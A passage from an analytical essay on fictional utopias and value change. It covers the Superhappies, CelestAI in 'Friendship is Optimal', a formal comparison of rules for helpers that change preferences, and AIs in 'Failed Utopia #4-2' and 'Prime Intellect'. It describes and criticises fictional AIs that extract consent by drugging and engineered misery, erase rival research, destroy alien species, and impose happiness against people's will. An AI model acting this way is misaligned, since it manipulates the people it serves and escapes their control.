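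These sisters already have the painlessness that the Lady 3rd wants for every child, and they have lost toes because of it. So a child's wish for pain to stop is a poor guide to what the child needs, unless whoever grants the wish also protects the child from the injuries that pain would have helped prevent. Parents and doctors can provide some of that protection. In early observations of a related condition, nearly 20 percent of patients died before the age of three, but *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* (2026) credits earlier diagnosis and close supervision with much better results since. The old death rate overstates the danger of painlessness, because people with that condition also cannot sweat properly and may die of overheating.

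People who cannot feel bodily pain can still suffer in other ways. *When Pain Cannot Protect* (Rangith, 2026) describes a woman in her early twenties with an SCN9A mutation who had never felt pain. She entered a psychiatric ward after an overdose and repeated self-harm, and had a diagnosis of emotionally unstable personality disorder. The Superhappies would have to change much more than nerves to end human suffering.

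Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, resembles them more closely because she has little anxiety as well as little pain. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reported her case without naming her. At 66 she had a thumb operation that is normally very painful, and in hospital afterwards she took no painkiller stronger than paracetamol. She had often noticed burns only after smelling her own flesh burning. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She also said she often forgot words mid-sentence.

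Cameron's condition involves FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She carries a common variant that makes the enzyme less active, and she also lacks about 8,000 letters of DNA near its gene. Her blood contained about 70 percent more anandamide than that of four other people. When Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues made the same deletion in human cells, the FAAH gene's activity fell by about half (*Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, 2023). They also found that 797 genes were at least twice as active in Cameron's skin cells as in those of four other women, and that 348 were at most half as active. Skin cells from one patient are limited evidence about a brain, but they suggest that her mutations do much more than reduce pain.

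Drugs that block FAAH have not reproduced her condition. Couttas, Hoffmann and colleagues reviewed the trials in *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* (2026) and found a modest benefit for people dependent on cannabis, but none for post-traumatic stress or osteoarthritis pain.

Pearce calls Cameron a proof of concept, but he overstates the case when he says that she is unimpaired by any functional measure. Habib and colleagues found that, besides her memory lapses, she had lost some use of her right thumb and had severe degeneration in one hip, both without the pain that would usually send someone to a doctor. According to Forbes' *No Pain, FAAH-OUT* (2023), she broke an arm while roller-skating as a child and didn't know until her mother saw it hanging strangely.

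Cameron's case shows that a person can live into old age, raise children and be cheerful with hardly any pain or anxiety. This counts against the common belief that people need misery to appreciate happiness. But she is one person, and doctors met her only because she had survived her injuries. The questionnaires covered the previous two weeks, so they don't show whether she has grieved or had her heart broken. Her case also can't be used to test Pearce's gradients, because a burn gives her hardly any signal, pleasant or unpleasant.

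### "Serious Stories" and the path of courage

In *Serious Stories*, published three weeks before the first chapter of *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone should want to live without pain, even if engineers could build a perfect replacement for it. Writing manuals had taught him that stories are about people's pain, and he could not think of a story worth reading about a world where nothing went wrong. From this he argued that a world without pain or sorrow contains no stories worth reading, and that nobody would want to live in a world they wouldn't want to read about, so a good life needs a little pain.

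Yudkowsky then raised several objections to the idea that a good life needs pain because good stories do. Assassins can improve a story, but hardly anyone's life feels emptier without them, so what makes a good story may not make a good life. Stories may need striving but not pain. They also have to exaggerate to affect a reader, and pain is easier to exaggerate than pleasure, since a novice can cause agony in seconds and nobody can cause equal pleasure so easily. If that is why the great stories are tragedies, the problem is how weakly humans feel happiness, which better engineering might correct.

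Yudkowsky also considered George Orwell's view that people can imagine happiness only as relief from effort or pain. On this view, a family that has gone hungry enjoys a roast goose more than a family that has always eaten cake. Yudkowsky replied that he had never heard of people born unable to feel pain finding a shortage of pleasure unbearable. Pearce told Raal that anyone who wants contrast can have it between +70 and +100.

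Yudkowsky thought Pearce was very probably right that abolishing suffering is feasible, but he preferred what he called the path of courage. On that path, people would remove the kind of pain that destroys a mind, make minds harder to damage, and keep other kinds of pain. There would still be broken legs and broken hearts but "no broken people". The Pilot's last words in the True Ending, about living and occasionally being unhappy, express much the same preference.

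One commenter objected that the essay never says where tolerable pain ends, and asked whether anyone had shown that pain does destroy minds. Yudkowsky himself wondered whether he preferred this path only because it was the smaller change. Children who grew up in that milder world would not think of it as already improved, and might see a broken heart as the next thing to cure. He ended by saying he didn't know whether there was any point in delaying the last step.

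The path of courage would not resolve the Lady 3rd's objection either. It would spare children the worst pain, but a child with a broken leg would still call for the pain to stop, and she has promised to answer that call even if it takes 65,536 ships. An adult may decide to keep some pain for the sake of a richer life, but deciding this for a child requires showing that the child will be better off, and the adult's taste for tragedy is weak evidence of that.

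### Bodily pain, embarrassment and heartbreak

The Lady 3rd treats bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict as three cases of one problem, but people would lose something different by giving up each one. Bodily pain is the easiest to give up. It mainly serves to prevent injury, and most people would happily replace it with an equally effective painless alarm.

Embarrassment depends on caring what other people think. The story contains good evidence against keeping it. When the Lady 3rd asks which plan for the Babyeaters currently seems best, the Confessor explains that humans feel ashamed when they name the better of two bad plans, so they avoid comparing them. Akon finds even the explanation embarrassing. But the same shame makes it harder for a committee to get comfortable with an atrocity. A Superhappy version of embarrassment would have to keep the knowledge that you have behaved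 badly and the wish to put it right. Yudkowsky wanted to keep something similar, the pain of knowing that you shouldn't have put a friend's finger in the fire.

Romantic trouble is the hardest to remove without taking away something else, because it arises when one person wants another who is free to want someone else. To abolish it, the Superhappies would have to change whom people love so that their affections match, or make rejection stop hurting. Removing the hurt might be harmless if a rejected lover fell from 95 to 75 on Pearce's scale and still longed for the other person. It is hard to say whether that would be the same love. Some people would be glad to love with less anguish, while others think that being badly hurt by losing someone is part of loving them.

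The argument from children also supports the three changes unequally. It is strongest for bodily pain and weaker for embarrassment, which babies do not feel. It does not support abolishing romantic trouble, since small children have none. The Lady 3rd's only remaining argument for that change is that human unhappiness hurts her people, and she has already said that they could edit their own sympathy if they had to. If adults' heartbreak distresses the Superhappies, editing their sympathy would be simpler than rebuilding every human who might fall in love.

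### Whether the Superhappies are wireheads

Many readers first object that a life of constant pleasure would be wireheading. The essay on All The Tropes argues that this objection doesn't apply to the Superhappies, because they still have their friendships and curiosity. John Stuart Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied, but the essay points out that the choice here is between Socrates dissatisfied and Archimedes satisfied.

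A note to the same essay adds that wanting and liking use different circuits in the brain, so the rats in the wireheading experiments may have kept pressing the lever without enjoying it. Pearce told Raal that scientists should call the brain's "pleasure centers" desire centers. He rejects wireheading as a model for the future because it makes people equally happy whatever happens, whereas raising their usual mood would let them go on caring about their work and each other.

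The Superhappies also care about more than their own feelings. Their first spokesman weeps on learning that humans do not share thoughts during sex, because his people have searched the stars for love and found none. A wirehead could have stayed at home and induced the feeling of finding it. The crew collapses over the Babyeater children instead of switching off its sympathy. Even the plan to remove sympathetic pain in a hopeless case would keep the urge to help, which is the part of sympathy that benefits the sufferers. The crew does go to the ship's Pleasuring Center to recover, but that does not make the Superhappies indifferent to the world.

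So an objector needs a more specific complaint than that happiness makes people idle or shallow. One is that the Superhappies are simpler than humans in other ways. By nature they do not say things they disbelieve, a category in which the Lady 3rd includes humour, modesty and fiction. But none of these has much to do with pain, and the Superhappies could learn humour without learning to suffer. A better objection comes from *Serious Stories*, where Yudkowsky was unsure how many large parts of human nature anyone could delete before the rest collapsed into something that merely maximizes pleasure. The Superhappies removed their own pain without collapsing, but their minds had always shared thoughts and feelings with one another, and human minds might not fare as well after the same change.

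## CelestAI and the rule that minds may be changed only with consent

The Superhappies would change people whether or not they agreed. CelestAI, the AI in Iceman's *Friendship is Optimal*, can change minds at least as thoroughly, but its programmer allowed it to do so only with the person's consent. The story shows CelestAI operating under that rule from the launch of a computer game to the dismantling of whole galaxies. CelestAI keeps to the wording of the rule, but the rule doesn't prevent most of what disturbs readers.

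### From a computer game to the end of Earth

The story opens in 2011, in a world where AI research is about thirty years ahead of the real one. Hasbro, the toy company that owns My Little Pony, wants to profit from the new cartoon's unexpected popularity with adults, so it hires Hofvarpnir Studios to make a game called Equestria Online. The studio's chief executive, Hanna, is one of the world's leading AI experts and loved My Little Pony as a child. She had built an AI called Loki for an earlier game, *The Fall of Asgard*, but the studio shut Loki down when it showed signs of wanting to take over the world.

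Hanna fears that somebody will soon release a badly designed AI that destroys humanity, and she wants a safer one in place first. She builds it as the game's version of Princess Celestia, who rules the ponies in the cartoon. According to TV Tropes, this shows tunnel vision, because she is rich enough to build whatever AI she thinks the world needs and doesn't have to limit it to ponies. The wiki also lists hints that she knew most of what would follow and thought it the best outcome available.

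One of the first players is David, who is lonely and has had no luck with women. His character befriends a shy unicorn named Butterscotch by suggesting she block a pony who keeps harassing her, and the game raises his kindness score by two. CelestAI controls Butterscotch and all the game's other non-player characters, though many players don't realize this at first. David and Butterscotch begin a romance.

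CelestAI then invents uploading and negotiates a deal with Hasbro to offer it to the public. Lars, who has a financial stake in the game, dislikes the deal but supports it for the money and the chance to take credit. Many of the first people to upload are already dying. Others have something to escape, like Rachel, a girl whose mother abuses her. She runs away to an uploading center and becomes a winged filly named Almond Tart. CelestAI persuades David by telling him that most attractive women at college chase a minority of bad boys, and that everyone who told him girls want a nice guy was lying. He becomes a unicorn named Light Sparks.

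Many of the people who leave did essential but unsatisfying jobs, so life gets worse for those who stay. Lars complains that his fortune is becoming worthless. Suicide bombers attack the centers in Afghanistan, to no effect. CelestAI deletes every copy of Hanna's research it can find online. It also persuades as many programmers as possible to emigrate, targeting those who could build a rival. Steven Bukal, a LessWrong reader who sent Iceman comments on the story, warned that newcomers would wonder why nobody ever tries to switch CelestAI off. He assumed it had made itself invincible before doing anything that would make enemies.

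Hanna, who wrote CelestAI's rules, also emigrates to its servers. Most people become ordinary ponies, unicorns or winged ponies, but she becomes Princess Luna, Celestia's sister in the cartoon. The story hints that she and CelestAI are lovers.

Within a few decades only one man is left on Earth, and he dies without agreeing to emigrate. CelestAI then turns the planet into computing hardware, killing all remaining animals and plants. It does the same to the solar system, then the rest of the Milky Way, and sends copies of itself to other galaxies. Hundreds of millions of years later most emigrants are still not bored, partly because they can ask CelestAI to remove their boredom.

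### CelestAI's instructions

Iceman's blurb puts the aim and the consent rule in one sentence, promising that Princess Celestia will satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies and that "it will be completely consensual". The events of the story fill in the details:

1. CelestAI must satisfy human values as fully as it can.
2. It must do this through friendship and ponies.
3. It may upload only people who have agreed in speech or writing, and it may not coerce them into agreeing.
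4. It may alter a mind only if the person fundamentally wants the change and has agreed to it in speech or writing.
5. A human is anything with a brain built sufficiently like a human one.

CelestAI must also tell the truth in some situations. In others it seldom lies, because people would stop trusting it if it did, but it leaves things out and chooses its words carefully. Hanna set no limit on how much matter it could use.

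### Obeying the rules to the letter

Hanna meant the first rule to give people an enjoyable game. But players have to log off sometimes, perhaps to an illness or a miserable job, and CelestAI cannot do much about those through a screen. It can satisfy many more of their values by uploading them into the game, so a product meant to please customers ends up replacing the world they live in. Uploading also lets CelestAI measure how satisfied they are. It awards points called bits, and Light Sparks notices that he got four times as many for an epiphany as for particularly good sex. He wonders whether the epiphany really made him four times as happy.

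Lars has a bad month because of the second rule. He thinks ponies are girly, but he emigrates and becomes a pony named Hoppy Times. He later settles into a life of drinking and sex, which he could have had in a human body at a simulated nightclub. An AI free to use any means would have had no reason to turn him into something he despised.

Lars's case also shows how little the third rule requires. At one of the centers, CelestAI serves him a single virtual beer and he gets drunk, apparently because it has put a large dose of alcohol into his real blood. This makes it easier to talk him into emigrating. Most courts and hospitals would reject an agreement made in that state, but Hanna's rule requires only that the person say the right words, even if they are drunk or don't understand them. Lars protests that arranging events until someone gives in is coercion. CelestAI replies that this doesn't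 meet the definition of coercion in its programming. CelestAI has obeyed its instructions, but that doesn't settle whether consent obtained this way is worth anything.

The fourth rule should have protected Lars's mind, but it gives CelestAI a reason to keep him unhappy until he agrees to be changed. A month after emigrating, he learns that CelestAI could have altered his brain on the first day so that he enjoyed being a pony. He admits that he would have refused, then demands to know why it didn't arrange things so that he would want the change. CelestAI stares at him until he realizes that it has done exactly that. He asks for the alteration and gets it. If CelestAI could have changed him without asking, it would have spared him the month, but he would have had no say.

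The rule also has a gap, because it protects only minds that already exist. Emigrants live in shards, which are versions of Equestria that CelestAI designs around one or a few humans and fills with ponies made to suit those humans. Light Sparks's shard has about twenty mares for every stallion, and Lars's has nearly a hundred. When David emigrates, CelestAI turns Butterscotch from a character it was playing into a person with her own neural network. She remembers most of her history in the game, but CelestAI leaves out the constant bullying.

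Butterscotch did not consent to having those memories or to loving David, and could not have done so before she existed. The rule stops CelestAI from changing David to suit the available women without his agreement, but it allows CelestAI to create a woman who suits him. Designed ponies are perfectly happy with their lives. Iceman has said outside the story that CelestAI values them as highly as it values humans, so it presumably satisfies Butterscotch's values too, which is easy because it chose those values.

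The fifth rule determines who gets this protection. It defines humans by their brains, which makes sense because a definition based on the body would have stopped applying to people as soon as they became ponies. In a distant galaxy, CelestAI finds a six-limbed species that hardly anyone would call human, but their brains fit the definition, so it persuades them to upload. It kills other intelligent species that don't fit and uses their planets as raw material.

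Hanna probably couldn't have saved those species just by telling CelestAI to give their lives some weight. Suppose a planet has ten billion inhabitants, and its matter could run a trillion uploaded minds. Taking the planet apart would gain CelestAI a trillion lives if the inhabitants counted for nothing, and still 990 billion if they counted as much as humans, so an AI that simply added up lives would do it. A species that qualifies as human is safer mainly because CelestAI needs its members' consent. For example, Earth's last man kept his planet until he died, although CelestAI had a use for it.

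### Why CelestAI is a near miss

Hanna's earlier AI, Loki, failed in the simplest way, because its goal had nothing to do with people's welfare. The AI that planned the smile plague had a better goal but measured it badly. CelestAI avoids both mistakes, because it knows in great detail what people care about and cares about those things too.

CelestAI's treatment of Light Sparks shows how well it models people's values. Emigrants can walk on four legs as soon as they arrive because CelestAI adds the skill to their minds during uploading. It could presumably add magic in the same way, but Light Sparks has to learn magic from scratch by working through puzzles, almost certainly because he enjoys learning. CelestAI also lets ponies be unhappy, and "dying" means some pain and a trip to the hospital. It lets a few people die permanently if they ask and it is convinced that death would satisfy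 their values. An AI that only maximized happiness scores would have no reason to do any of this.

Hanna made mistakes in defining how CelestAI may help and whom it must help. The limit on how it may help comes from a contract with a toy company. If the contract had been for a racing game, she might have built an AI that satisfied human values through friendship and fast cars, and much of the plot could have stayed the same. One LessWrong reader suggested that Iceman remove enough of Hasbro's property from the story to sell it as a book.

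A 2016 post on the Eldraeverse blog, which accompanies a series of science fiction stories, described *Friendship is Optimal* as a perfect example of what happens when someone creating a god gets only the tiniest detail wrong. The detail has such large effects because CelestAI is an optimizer. A human employee with a badly worded job description usually fills the gaps with common sense and stops when the work is good enough. CelestAI never stops, because there is always more matter to turn into computers, and it treats anything its instructions don't cover as material.

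According to the Eldraeverse post, humanity was still extraordinarily lucky. Most people survive as minds recognizably descended from their former selves, with their values satisfied, and the story's other AI projects would probably have done worse.

### Whether ponies are only a means

The phrase "through friendship and ponies" could restrict CelestAI's methods or be part of its goal. On the first reading, CelestAI wants people's values to be satisfied, whatever the cause, but can itself act only through friendship and ponies. On the second, it cares only about the satisfaction that friendship and ponies produce.

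The difference matters for someone who is already content. Suppose a pianist loves the feeling of playing with ten fingers and rates her life 80 out of 100. The numbers here are invented.

| What happens to the pianist | Satisfaction from any source | Satisfaction through friendship and ponies |
|---|---|---|
| She stays human | 80 | 0 |
| She becomes a pony, with hooves and her old tastes | 60 | 60 |
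| She becomes a pony and asks CelestAI to change her tastes | 95 | 95 |

If CelestAI counts satisfaction from any source, it should leave her at the piano unless it expects her to ask for new tastes. If it counts only satisfaction that comes through friendship and ponies, it should want her to emigrate even if she keeps her old tastes and is less happy. Its behaviour in the story fits both readings, because it wants everyone to emigrate but is also persuasive enough to expect nearly everyone to reach the third row eventually. The second reading has slight support, since CelestAI keeps correcting itself to add the words about friendship and ponies when it says that it satisfies values.

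CelestAI often changes the ponies to suit people. The ponies are vegetarian, but it grows plants that taste like meat for people who miss it. It shortens pregnancy to three months, makes birth painless and removes tedious bodily functions, but keeps sex and eating because many people enjoy them. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI departs from the cartoon partly so that it has to change people's minds less. This fits the idea that ponies are a restriction it is trying to work around.

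But uploading also changes people. Besides learning to walk, emigrants acquire ponies' social gestures and begin to find ponies physically attractive. CelestAI makes these changes as part of the procedure, so it apparently treats consent to emigrate as consent to them, even if the person never thought to ask about their future tastes. Lars later asks for a more thorough change of this kind.

So ponies start as a restriction on CelestAI and become something that people want. If Hanna could delete "and ponies" from CelestAI's instructions a century after everyone had emigrated, CelestAI would probably have to go on providing ponies, because by then the emigrants would be attracted to ponies and used to living as them. An auditor who checked only whether people had what they wanted would find nothing wrong, and could not tell that the wish had come from a marketing decision at Hasbro.

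One reader argued on LessWrong, evidently as a joke, that CelestAI never had to turn people into ponies, since official spin-off films include human characters and people could therefore stay human without leaving the franchise. CelestAI uses this kind of argument from wording on other people, but in the story it shows no interest in this one.

### As horror and as a future worth having

According to a second TV Tropes page, some readers missed Iceman's warning so completely that someone had to tell them the story was cosmic horror and not wish fulfilment. The essayist Gwern wrote in *MLP*, a long review of the cartoon and its fans, that the story had split readers surprisingly evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a horrifying dystopia. This was Gwern's impression, not the result of a survey. The reaction Gwern gave as typical combines both views: "I think MLP:FiO would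 be hell, but it's better than our world today".

Petal Chatoyance makes the fullest case for the utopia in *My Recent Polish MLP Magazine Interview!*, arguing that CelestAI solves the problem of evil, the question of why a good and all-powerful God would let children die of cancer. CelestAI knows everything about its emigrants, controls everything that happens to them, and makes sure that each event helps satisfy their values. Chatoyance thinks this refutes the usual excuse that God permits evil for the sake of free will, because emigrants remain free even though evil disappears. She compares CelestAI to a good parent, who tries to keep arbitrary tragedy out of a child's life.

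A commenter replied that a child whose parents do everything for them never learns anything. Light Sparks is a fairly good answer to this. CelestAI gives him difficulties because he values overcoming them. Unlike a sick child, he would choose his difficulties.

Chatoyance concedes that there is little to write about in such a world. She thinks all drama is suffering, and most fan stories in the setting end soon after the main character uploads because only a "travelogue about being content and satisfied" would be left. *Serious Stories* argues that a good life must be worth reading about. Chatoyance would happily live in this world anyway, but she sets most of her fiction elsewhere.

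Her argument covers only what happens inside Equestria. To an alien whose species fails the brain test, CelestAI is a powerful being that destroys everyone and has no reason to stop. Such aliens face a worse version of the problem of evil, because this god causes the evil itself for the benefit of its favourites. A reader could approve of everything that happens to Light Sparks and still think CelestAI is among the worst things that could happen to the universe. Readers who call the story a utopia usually have the emigrants in mind, and it may be one for them if uploading preserves people rather than replacing them with copies.

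The Eldraeverse post raises a different objection, that it is horrifying for CelestAI to make new minds to satisfy other people's values without first checking whether those values are sane or ethical. CelestAI cannot judge anyone morally. If a man enjoyed being cruel, it could change him only with his consent, and if he refused, its instructions would favour giving him ponies to be cruel to. It might design the ponies not to mind, which would spare them, but he would go on being cruel for as long as he lived, possibly forever.

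The post doesn't object to the ponies themselves. The Eldraeverse's author has also invented a superintelligence, the Transcend, and says it would gladly satisfy someone's values through friendship and ponies if that were the best way to do it, though with tighter consent rules and ethical limits. This comparison helps show which parts of CelestAI's design are at fault. Making ponies optional would have spared Lars a month of misery, but he could still have agreed to emigrate while drunk, and the aliens would still have died. Tighter consent rules would have helped Lars, but to protect the aliens, CelestAI would also have needed a wider view of who matters and a rule against taking what belongs to them.

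### What Iceman has written since

In a LessWrong comment collected in *All of iceman's Comments + Replies*, Iceman compared CelestAI with Clippy, a hypothetical AI that turns everything into paperclips and a common example in writing on AI risk. Iceman called Clippy "an amusing fiction" and said CelestAI was much more likely to exist, because more people would try to build it and the internet has more discussion of My Little Pony than of paperclips.

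The comment's solemn style suggests that it was partly a joke, but its first reason is serious. Nobody wants a universe of paperclips, but a company might well pay for an AI that keeps customers happy inside its own product. The second reason is weaker. More text about a subject makes a language model write about it more readily, but that is different from making the model try to bring it about. One reader replied that CelestAI would be a fairly good outcome compared with other possibilities, and doubted that the most likely outcome would be as good.

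Elsewhere Iceman has defended AI companions like the one David falls in love with. When another LessWrong member questioned whether AI partners were good for their users, Iceman asked, "Compared to what alternative?" and said many men were already suffering. CelestAI could say the same about David. But Iceman also advised against two commercial companion services, Replika and character.ai, because of how they censored conversations. After a similar dispute over a storytelling program, Iceman concluded that people should run such software on their own computers. David doesn't have that choice with Butterscotch, who exists only on CelestAI's servers.

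Iceman distrusts anyone who claims to control people for their benefit, and wrote that "It's for your own good" is "almost never true". In the same discussion, Iceman criticized Yudkowsky for favouring a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that would settle who controls the future. Iceman called this the ultimate paternalism without buy-in and thought everyone would rationally unite against whoever tried it. CelestAI does something very similar when it erases Hanna's research and recruits the programmers who might have used it, but it avoids the backlash mainly by persuading people one at a time.

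Iceman was a long-time donor to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute but has since become a critic, saying that it achieved little of note in a decade. Iceman also came to doubt that AI would develop as it does in the story. Iceman did not expect systems trained by deep learning, the method behind today's language models, to suddenly improve themselves beyond human control or to turn on their makers after seeming to cooperate. Another member replied that nobody should have expected a sudden takeoff until AI could develop its own software without a skilled programmer's close help, which it could not do at the time.

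## The difference between satisfying a preference and changing it

Lars hated being a pony until he let CelestAI alter his brain, and then he enjoyed it. His surroundings did not change. A helper can always close the gap between what people want and what they have by changing either the world or their values.

To separate satisfying a preference from changing it, let u(w; v) be how well a world w satisfies a set of values v, and let v0 be a person's present values. The world w includes what happens to the person's own mind, so people can score a future badly because they would have stopped caring about something in it.

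### Four rules for a helper

Suppose a woman wants above all to swim the English Channel. A very capable helper could leave her alone, help her train, or alter her mind so that all she wants is to swim ten lengths of the local pool. She may never manage the Channel, even with help, but she could easily satisfy the new desire every day. The scores below are invented.

| What the helper does | Score by her present values | Score by the new values |
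|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 45 | 35 |
| Helps her train for the Channel | 60 | 30 |
| Replaces her ambition with the easy one | 10 | 95 |

The helper might follow any of these rules:

1. The present-values rule: choose w to maximize u(w; v0).
2. The any-values rule: choose both w and v to maximize u(w; v).
3. The consent rule: do the same, but keep v at v0 unless the person says yes to a change.
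4. The endorsement rule: do the same, but keep v at v0 unless the person, reasoning from v0, would endorse the change on reflection.

Under the present-values rule, the helper trains her, because 60 is the best score in the first column. Under the any-values rule, it gives her the easy ambition, which scores 95. The 10 in the first column doesn't count against this plan, because by the time she swims her ten lengths she no longer has the values that produced that score.

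CelestAI follows something close to the consent rule, so what happens to the swimmer depends on whether she agrees. Under the endorsement rule, which is close to extrapolated volition, it depends on what she would think if she understood herself and the change better. She might realize she only wanted to impress her father, and be glad to give up on swimming the Channel. If she would still want to swim it, the helper trains her.

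### Why it pays to keep asking

The consent rule looks like a compromise, but it gives the helper a reason to try to persuade her. Suppose an attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, and that a refusal costs nothing because the helper can go on training her as before. The expected score of asking is

0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67,

which is better than the 60 she would get if the helper never raised the subject. With a chance of success p, the expected score is 60 + 35p. This is above 60 whenever p is above zero, so the helper should ask even if it is nearly sure that she will refuse.

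It should also ask again. If each attempt had an independent 20 percent chance of success, there would be an 89 percent chance that she agreed by the tenth, and the expected score would be about 91. People often become more stubborn when nagged, so the tenth attempt would probably be less likely to succeed than the first. But a patient helper could wait to ask until a morning when the sea was freezing and she had just failed a trial swim.

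It could even arrange such a morning. Suppose it trains her badly for a while, so that her unchanged life scores only 50, and this raises the chance that she agrees to 60 percent. The expected score is then 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 50 = 77, which is higher than if it trained her well and asked her honestly. CelestAI treats Lars this way during his month of misery.

The designer could deduct c points from the helper's score for each refusal. A single attempt with a 20 percent chance of success would then be worth making only if c were below 8.75. The penalty would stop some of the nagging, but also some offers that the woman would have been glad to hear. It would give the helper another reason to be persuasive, since fewer refusals would mean fewer penalties.

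The endorsement rule mostly removes this incentive, because a good sales pitch doesn't alter what she would have endorsed on reflection. The rule works only if the helper starts from the values she had before it began talking to her. Otherwise it could talk her into new values and then report, correctly, that she endorses them.

### Scores by different values

The any-values rule tacitly assumes that a 95 by the new values and a 60 by the old ones are on the same scale. Expected utility theory doesn't provide such a scale. It describes how one set of values ranks outcomes and gambles between them, but the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

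Suppose we halve every score in the second column of the table. A woman with the new values would make the same choices as before, but her life at the pool now scores 47.5. Under the any-values rule, the helper should therefore train her for the Channel, although nothing about her, the pool or the sea has changed. The consent rule relies on the same comparison between values, so the case for asking her disappears too. Asking now scores 0.2 × 47.5 + 0.8 × 60 = 57.5, which is less than 60.

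A designer could set the scale by giving the worst possible world 0 and the best possible world 100 under each set of values. The helper would then get a definite answer, but the method favours values that are easy to satisfy completely. The best plan would be to make the woman want exactly the life she already has, which would score 100 and require nothing beyond the operation.

Another way is to measure how satisfied she feels. CelestAI seems to do something like this when it awards bits. Feelings may well be at least roughly comparable before and after a change of values. But the woman wants to swim the Channel, which is different from wanting the feeling of having swum it. A helper that goes by the feeling assumes that her ambition matters only for how it makes her feel, and she might reasonably disagree.

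People compare lives lived by different values. Most would say that a man who has given up a lifelong feud is better off, even if he had pursued it very successfully. They say this because they think peace is worth wanting and revenge isn't, not because they have compared how well his preferences were satisfied before and after. A helper would also need a view about which values are good before it could use the any-values rule sensibly.

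### Children, and a poet who hates poetry

The present-values rule avoids the problem because it only ever uses one set of values. Its drawback is clearest with a child. Suppose a helper records a boy's values when he is six and cares most about diggers. When he is thirty and wants to get married, the helper will still be trying to get him diggers. By its own rule, the helper should have stopped him from losing interest, since a man who doesn't care about diggers won't help to collect them. Parents, by contrast, are supposed to bring up a child to value things he can't yet appreciate.

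Recording the boy's values again on every birthday would let them change as he grew up, but each new record would also reflect any influence the helper had had on them. If the helper had spent the year keeping him away from everything except diggers, the new record would be much the same as the old one. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues made this point about AI systems that learn a person's preferences and then act on them. They call the result lock-in, and warn that learning the preferences again may not undo it, because the person may ask to stay as they are.

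The present-values rule may not even preserve present values. Carroll and colleagues adapted an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and by his present values it should. Once he becomes a poet, however, he hates the life. By helping him become one, the assistant has changed what he wants, but the rule still requires it to keep encouraging him.

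The endorsement rule seems to do better with both of them. Derek might drop his ambition if he knew what it would do to him, and most six-year-olds want to grow up. But a six-year-old who knew much more and thought much better would hardly be a child any longer, so the helper has to work out how he would grow up before asking whether he would approve. He could grow up in many ways, and might approve of each one afterwards.

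Carroll and colleagues count extrapolated volition among the proposals that treat one set of preferences as the correct one. They see nothing wrong with this if the designer chooses the set well, but choosing it requires a moral judgement that the mathematics doesn't provide. They also doubt that anyone could find out what an ideally informed person would want, and they cite a philosopher who thought an ideal judge would have to be omniscient.

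### An AI that may not touch minds

A designer might try to avoid these choices by forbidding the AI to alter anyone's mind. Yudkowsky imagined such an AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2", a very short story from January 2009, shortly before *Three Worlds Collide*. The AI's maker wanted people to be happy and gave it 107 precautions, including one against ever tampering with a human's mind or personality.

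Stephen Grass, a happily married man, wakes up in a stone cell on Mars. He is young again and a fingertip he lost years ago has been restored, but his wedding ring is missing. The AI, which appears as a withered old person, tells him that men and women can't make each other as happy as possible unless it alters their minds, and it doesn't want to do that. So it has sent all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere else, and created new partners for both. Stephen's partner, who was created five minutes ago and is the most beautiful woman he has ever seen, is in the cell with him.

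Stephen objects, but the AI had already predicted every argument he could make. It knows that humans would never have wanted it to work like this, but its maker didn't program it to care. It intends him to be happy "even against your will". One precaution does work, which is that the AI has to die once 90 percent of humanity has asked it to. This happens before Stephen leaves the cell, but the AI's changes to the world remain.

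The AI expects humanity to be considerably happier in about a week. Stephen wants his wife, Helen, and the AI doesn't change that wish. But it has put him decades of travel away from her, next to someone it designed to suit him, and it tells him that Helen won't stay faithful for that long. Loneliness and attraction will probably change his values, which the AI may not do directly. His new life is a catastrophe by v0, but it may be very good by the values he will have in a few years. The AI judges by those later values, so it is still following the any-values rule.

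One reader asked what could go wrong with wishing for a future in which he would not regret having made the wish. Another replied that the genie would remove his capacity for regret, and someone added that killing him would be easier. The first reader had tried to rule this out by defining "I" as his present self, only better informed. Under that definition, his wish is a version of the endorsement rule, and a genie that followed the definition could not grant the wish by changing or killing him.

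### An AI that does as people ask

Stephen's AI overrules people's wishes in order to make them happy. The AI in Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (written in 1994, published online in 2002) has almost the opposite fault. Prime Intellect obeys the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. It may not harm a human or let one come to harm, it must obey humans unless that would cause harm, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two laws. After it gains control over physical matter, it abolishes death and moves everyone into a simulated universe where it grants nearly any wish.

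Prime Intellect leaves people much as they were unless they ask for something else. Some become animals or do without bodies. Others, called Death Jockeys, arrange to die painfully for sport, and it brings them back each time. Before it locked him out of its controls, its programmer, Lawrence, forbade it to probe how human minds work, so it can't rewrite people on its own initiative.

The ban doesn't stop people from rewriting themselves. Prime Intellect isn't allowed to work out which neuron does what, but it will stimulate a particular neuron if someone tells it to, because that order describes a physical act. Some people become wireheads this way. They search for their pleasure centers one neuron at a time, turn everything up as far as it will go, and never do anything again. Each request came from the values they had at that moment, so an AI that tried only to satisfy wishes still destroyed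 these people.

Caroline, who has hated this world for nearly six hundred years, argues that everyone will eventually succumb, because nobody who does ever comes back. Suppose each person has a 0.1 percent chance of succumbing in any year. After 600 years about 55 percent of people would still be free, but after 10,000 years fewer than 1 in 20,000 would be. The argument works only if the yearly chance stays above some minimum. If it fell as people got used to resisting, many might hold out forever. For example, if the chance were 10 percent in the first century and halved each century after that, about 81 percent of people would never succumb.

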